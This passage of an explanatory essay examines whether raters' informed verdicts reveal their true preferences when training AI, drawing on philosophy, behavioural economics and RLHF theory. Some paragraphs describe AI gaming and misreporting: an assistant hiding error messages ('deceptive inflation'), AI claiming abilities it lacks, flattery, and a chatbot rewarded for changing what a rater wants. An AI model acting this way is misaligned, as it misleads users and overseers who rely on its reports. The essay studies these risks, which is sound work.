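Another reply is that the tools for checking improve along with the models. For example, Kenton and colleagues' AI judge stayed reliable for longer when it had critiques of the solutions. But raters would still do worse unless such tools improved at least as fast as the errors became harder to spot.

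Both replies are much more convincing for mathematics and programming than for advice. No computer can verify whether Priya should apologize to her sister, and a long research plan may contain hundreds of judgments that nobody can check separately. For tasks like these, it seems reasonable to expect raters to miss a growing share of the errors. We can't estimate how large that share will be from today's experiments, because most of them used hurried raters and questions that someone could already answer.

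### What researchers could test now

As in sandwiching, researchers can simulate the problem by withholding a known answer from the raters and any AI critic. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents looked for a new way to train models. The experimenters already had a successful method from a human paper that the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that method's gains. Owen and Bye write that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

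A rater experiment could build on this by having one group read only the agents' reports, estimate how much of the human method's gain the agents had achieved, and then learn the true figure, 15 percent. A second group would also read an AI-written critique before estimating. If the critique brought their estimates closer to 15 percent, it would have informed them. But a critique that always recommended doubt would also improve the estimates in this case, so the test would need some reports of real successes too.

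Researchers could test whether the problem grows as the gap in expertise between the raters and the model widens. They might give the *TheoPhysEval* problems to physics students, physicists from other specialties and specialists, each with and without AI critiques. If the false positive rate rose steadily as raters' expertise fell, even with critiques, that would be a bad sign for tasks beyond everyone's expertise.

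The strongest models now give too few wrong answers to study. With web access, the weakest of the five agents that Chandra and colleagues tested got 29 problems wrong, but Astra got only one wrong. Researchers could ask Astra to argue for wrong answers, though errors made on request may be easier or harder to spot than ones it makes by itself. They would also need new problems regularly, because answers get published. One of the 50 solutions appeared in print soon after the experiments.

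Researchers could also use questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how an unfinished experiment will turn out. Raters would judge two AI predictions, read a critique, and judge them again. Once the experiment was finished, the researchers would score both judgments against the result.

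## Is the informed verdict what the rater truly prefers?

Suppose the pharmacist's note is correct, Joel understands it, and he switches to the answer that advises against antibiotics. We might naturally say he wanted this answer all along without realizing it. Economists and philosophers have argued about claims like this for decades, mostly while trying to work out what is good for a person.

### The case for yes

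In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences, which show in what they choose and say, from their informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. An actual preference that conflicts with the informed one is a mistake. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which he wrongly believes is the best treatment. B would do almost nothing for him, and medicine A is best. Harsanyi concludes that Ron's informed preference is for A, because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts.

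This doesn't allow an expert to overrule Ron's values. Harsanyi also considers terminally ill people who might become addicted to painkillers. Most would presumably want to keep taking them, but Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly, even if that left him in torment. Both choices, like Marta's choice of the warm answer, can be informed preferences if the person has thought carefully about the facts.

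Harsanyi excludes some preferences that more facts might not correct, such as compulsions, and tastes that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. A rater who picks the more scholarly answer to feel clever might keep that verdict no matter how many notes they read.

The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton both based their accounts of what is good for a person on what that person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Railton's version is about what the informed person would want their actual self to want in their actual situation, and this difference matters for rating answers. Once Joel has read the note, he no longer needs an answer explaining that antibiotics don't work on colds. If researchers ask which answer he would like to receive now, he might sensibly pick the friendlier one. They should ask which answer he would want to receive if he didn't already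 know this.

It isn't obvious why an informed choice should count for more than an uninformed one. David Enoch, another philosopher, compares the problem to fixing a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to fix. Likewise, if something is good for people simply because they want it, it's unclear why it should matter what they would want under better conditions.

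Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find a person's favorite ice cream, for example, we might have them cleanse their palate between flavors and taste the flavors in different orders. These precautions make sense even though no flavor is the right answer.

Joel's case is like the watch, because whether antibiotics cure colds doesn't depend on him. Marta's liking for a warm tone is more like a taste in ice cream. She has already read both answers, so she can't learn much from a note about how they sound. But she could learn from it what months of warm answers might do to her, which she can't learn from reading one.

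### Pharmacists and headache pills

Economists have used well-informed buyers as a benchmark for everyone else. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied why Americans pay extra for national brands in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*. In 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for its own brand, which had the same active ingredient and dose. In purchase records from 2004 to 2011, national brands made up 26 percent of the average household's headache remedy purchases, while they made up only 9 percent of pharmacists' purchases.

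The comparison depends on the assumption that a brand is really worth the same to informed and uninformed buyers. If so, the 17-point gap roughly estimates the share of purchases people would change if they chose as pharmacists do. The remaining 9 percent might reflect something pharmacists actually value, such as the packaging or a familiar name.

Experts may choose differently because they have different tastes, as Ines does, but Bronnenberg and colleagues have fairly good evidence against that explanation for headache pills. After they accounted for income, other personal characteristics, and where and when people shopped, pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. Health workers weren't more likely to buy store-brand salt or sugar, so they don't seem to be thriftier in general. Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and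 thought store brands were just as safe, occupation made little difference.

Expertise mattered much less for most food. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by an average of only 2 percent. Even chefs often pay for the brand when products may taste different. The gap was larger for salt, sugar and baking soda, where chefs bought store brands 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average consumer. The comparison therefore suggests that consumers make many mistakes when products are nearly identical, and few when there is more room for personal taste.

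A pharmacist also knows which facts matter and how to use them, so a short note may not make other people choose like pharmacists. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which telling consumers that active ingredients were similar had no discernible effect on what they chose.

They also warn that information could make some buyers worse off. If believing in a brand makes its pills work better, telling people that the store brand is identical could take away that benefit. Similarly, a nervous student may sleep well after a chatbot promises that they will pass an exam, then rate the answer poorly on learning that it promises this to everyone, even though it helped them sleep. Harsanyi would value that comfort according to the student's own informed preferences, though he expects people to give less weight to pleasures that depend on false beliefs.

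### Information that changes the person

Being fully informed would involve much more than reading a pharmacist's note. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that defining a person's good by what they would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. The following year, the philosopher Connie Rosati made two objections, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review.

Her first objection is that a fully informed version of a person might care about different things. For example, someone who freely points out their friends' faults may lack the capacity for empathy needed to fully understand how this feels to the friends. An informed version with that capacity might want them to be kinder, but it isn't clear why the actual person should care. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them loves it.

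The second objection is about comparing very different lives. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing peach ice cream over licorice. Anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that these arguments apply only if "full information" means knowing everything about the options. They don't rule out a more modest standard, such as knowing everything the person is capable of knowing. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis responding to Rosati, proposes counting people's ideals among the things that already motivate them. A tactless person who wishes they were kinder would then have a reason to listen to a kinder version of themselves.

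Researchers who study raters can make the even narrower claim that Joel prefers answer B when he knows that antibiotics don't act on viruses. They don't have to say what he would prefer if he knew everything. The pharmacist's note gives him one fact about the answers, unlike a label warning that chatbots tend to flatter people. It doesn't make him a pharmacist or change how he feels about illness.

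This avoids most of Rosati's problem but creates another, because a single true fact can mislead. Suppose answer A contains a trivial error and answer B a dangerous one, and a note mentions only the error in A. Some raters will switch to B. They know more than before, but they have moved away from the answer they would choose if they knew about both errors. A fair note therefore has to cover the serious faults in both answers, and even then the verdict depends on what the note included.

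### When there is no settled preference

Some economists doubt that people have a hidden, consistent set of preferences that better information would reveal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have chosen without those mistakes.

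In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given a mug, and then asked at what prices they would sell it back, valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether they already had the mug, but we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and perfect reasoning may not determine how. If it doesn't, he makes no error by taking the more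 prominent item. On this view, a rater could know every relevant fact and still give a verdict that depends on the page layout.

Joe's regrets may not show what he really wants, because regret depends on context too, as Infante and colleagues point out in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit when he was in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which version of himself is the true one may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when he gives it.

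Something similar could happen to Priya. On the evening of the argument with her sister, she might prefer an answer that takes her side. A month later, when she misses her sister, she might prefer one that suggests apologizing. Her preference could change this way without her learning anything new. A researcher who calls the second verdict her true preference would need a reason for choosing that moment over the first.

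How raters are asked can affect their verdicts as much as when they are asked. People who choose directly between two options sometimes rank them differently from people who price each one separately, and Infante and colleagues point out that neither method is obviously biased. Rating studies can differ in the same way, since raters may choose between answers in one study and score each answer alone in another.

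The order of information can matter too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. Researchers can test for this by giving all raters the same facts in a random order. Suppose 17 percent of raters still choose the flattering answer about antibiotics when they read one set of facts first, and 18 percent do when they read the other set first. Order makes almost no difference in that case. But suppose 55 percent prefer the answer supporting Priya when they read her side first, and only 35 percent do when they read her sister's side first. The average is 45 percent if half the raters read each side first, but it would change with a different split, so it doesn't reveal an underlying preference.

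Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs pay more than they have to. It is safe to assume they would prefer to pay less. The options can be ranked objectively by price, without deciding how to weigh health against cake. Joel's case is similar if he wants accurate advice, because one answer is more accurate than the other.

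*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the broader idea of correcting preferences without assuming a perfect reasoner inside each person. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well the person reasons. Joel's wish for accurate advice doesn't fit with choosing advice he now knows is wrong, so we can call the choice a mistake without making that assumption. This works less well when a person could reasonably give up either attitude, as in the debriefing experiments where some people kept their choices and dropped the rule.

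*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that approaches differ mainly in how they get from people's choices to the preferences that should count. Some require those preferences to be the same in every context, while others rely on consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that consumers are the judges of their own interests. Priya could stand by each of her verdicts when she gives it, so researchers who want one stable answer from her may have to overrule one.

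### Why choices alone can't settle it

Even if Joel has a settled preference, we can't infer it from his choices without some assumption about his mistakes. When he picks the flattering answer before reading the note, he may want flattery and be choosing well, or he may want the truth and be fooled by the answer.

His choice after reading the note doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers a person's behavior in every situation, including situations where the person has more information. If Joel switches to the accurate answer, each explanation can be extended to fit:

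| What Joel wants | Before the note: picks the flattering answer | After the note: picks the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | The answer fools him | He chooses well |
| Flattery | He chooses well | The note confuses him, and he chooses against his own wishes |

The second explanation sounds silly only because we already assume that relevant facts help people get what they want. How strong an assumption we need depends on whether Joel switches.

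Armstrong and Mindermann measure mistakes by regret, which is how much a person loses by not making the best choice. For a single pair of answers,

$$\text{regret} = \text{value of the better answer to the rater} - \text{value of the chosen answer to the rater}$$

Suppose first that the note neither changes what Joel wants nor increases his regret. If he switches from A to B, B must be worth at least as much to him as A, because otherwise switching would have increased his regret, so the second row of the table is impossible.

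But if Joel keeps A after reading the note, his regret hasn't changed, and it could be either zero or large both times. To conclude that he wants A, researchers need the stronger assumption that he makes no mistake once he has read the note. That assumption would fail if he didn't believe the pharmacist. A reversed verdict is therefore better evidence of a mistake than an unchanged verdict is of a preference. Real raters also choose somewhat randomly, so both conclusions are safer for patterns across many verdicts than for a single one.

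Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats it. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites for this hand, yet both lead her to call.

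The paper notes that, in practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she knows she will win, she probably wants the money. This informed comparison works because we assume that Alice can get what she wants when she can see all the cards.

Without any such assumption, we couldn't tell whether an AI system serves a person well. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever the system does, the person might have goals by which its regret is at least half as large as the worst possible. If a chatbot flattered Joel, his choices alone wouldn't show whether it was serving him well or very badly.

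### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues make a more specific assumption about raters' errors. In symbols, the expected value that guides raters in their model is

$$G_{\text{seen}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here $o$ is what the rater sees, and $s$ is something that might really have happened. $B(s \mid o)$ is how likely the rater thinks $s$ is after seeing $o$, and $G(s)$ is how much the rater values $s$. The rater chooses between two answers according to the difference in $G_{\text{seen}}$, with the usual random noise.

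Ordinary RLHF treats $G_{\text{seen}}$ as if it were $G$, so it rewards whatever looks best to raters. Averaged over everything the system does, the difference between the two is

$$\text{average } G_{\text{seen}} - \text{average } G = \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}$$

Suppose training replaces the system that does best with a different one that looks best. The left side must then rise, so raters must overestimate the new system's work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the harmful forms of these changes deceptive inflation and overjustification. An assistant that hides its error messages is an example of deceptive inflation. A coding assistant that fixes fewer bugs because it spends its time writing an impressive account of each fix would be an example of overjustification. Its account may be completely true, but the user would have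 been better off with more working code.

Developers can sometimes recover $G$ if they know what raters believed. In an invented example, raters compare medical answers they can't check. They think answers with citations are correct 90 percent of the time and answers without citations 50 percent. They choose the answer with citations 69 percent of the time, which is a difference of 0.8 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary training would therefore give an answer 0.8 points for having citations, even if the answer was wrong.

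Suppose raters care only about correctness, and a correct answer is worth $c$ points more than a wrong one. Raters believe citations raise the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, so $0.4c = 0.8$ and $c = 2$. The developer has worked out how much raters value correctness, even though the raters could never see which answers were correct. The developer can then train the chat model to give correct answers, if someone else can check them.

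But raters might also like citations for themselves. If having them is worth $v$ points, the equation becomes

$$0.4c + v = 0.8$$

Raters who care only about correctness fit this equation ($c = 2$, $v = 0$), and so do raters who don't care about it at all ($c = 0$, $v = 0.8$). More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. Lang and colleagues prove that in other cases, feedback determines everything about what the rater values except a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

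Giving raters information can supply the missing equation. Suppose researchers tell them that the citations were added at random, so answers with and without them are equally likely to be correct. Raters then have no reason to favor citations for correctness, and any remaining preference must come from $v$. If they now choose the answer with citations 55 percent of the time, $v$ is about 0.2, and $c$ is therefore 1.5.

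This calculation depends on raters believing the note and wanting the same things before and after they read it. The developer also has to know what raters believed before reading it. If they had thought that answers with citations were correct only 70 percent of the time, the 0.4 in the equation would be 0.2, and $c$ would be 3. Asking raters how likely they think each answer is to be correct would make their initial beliefs less uncertain, though people don't always report their beliefs accurately.

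### How the answer depends on the question

An informed verdict is most likely to show what a rater wants when the rater has stated an aim and the note corrects a factual error that bears on it. If Joel says he wants accurate medical advice, he can see that answer B serves that aim better without having a view about the good life. The note is unlikely to change his aim, and the order of the facts probably won't matter much. Researchers still have to check that the note is right, that it covers the serious faults in both answers, and that Joel believes it. If these checks pass and he switches to B, they can reasonably call his first verdict a mistake by his own standards.

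The case for treating an informed verdict as the rater's true preference is weaker for advice and tone. Facts can correct some of Priya's beliefs about the argument, such as whether her sister had already tried to apologize, but they can't determine how much loyalty she should expect from a sister, or whether she would rather feel supported tonight or be on good terms next month. Her informed verdict is a preference she has at a particular moment, with particular facts in mind. Researchers could ask her again on different days, presenting the same facts in a different order. If she gives the same verdict each time, they have a better reason to call it a settled preference. If her verdicts vary, each may still be sincere, and there may be no further fact that would show which one is right.

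The informed verdict is least reliable as evidence of what raters wanted when the information persuades them to want something else. Suppose Marta prefers a warm answer, then reads an essay arguing that warm chatbots make people dependent and that self-respecting adults should want plain answers, and switches to the plain one. She may have learned something about what warm answers would do to her, or the essay may have changed how much she values warmth. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest counting an influence as overriding a person's goals if it leads to choices that serve those goals badly. But to apply this test to Marta, researchers would already need to know how much she values warmth, which is what they were trying to find out.

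The problem would be worse if the chatbot she was rating had written the essay, because training on her second verdict could then reward the chatbot for changing what she wants.
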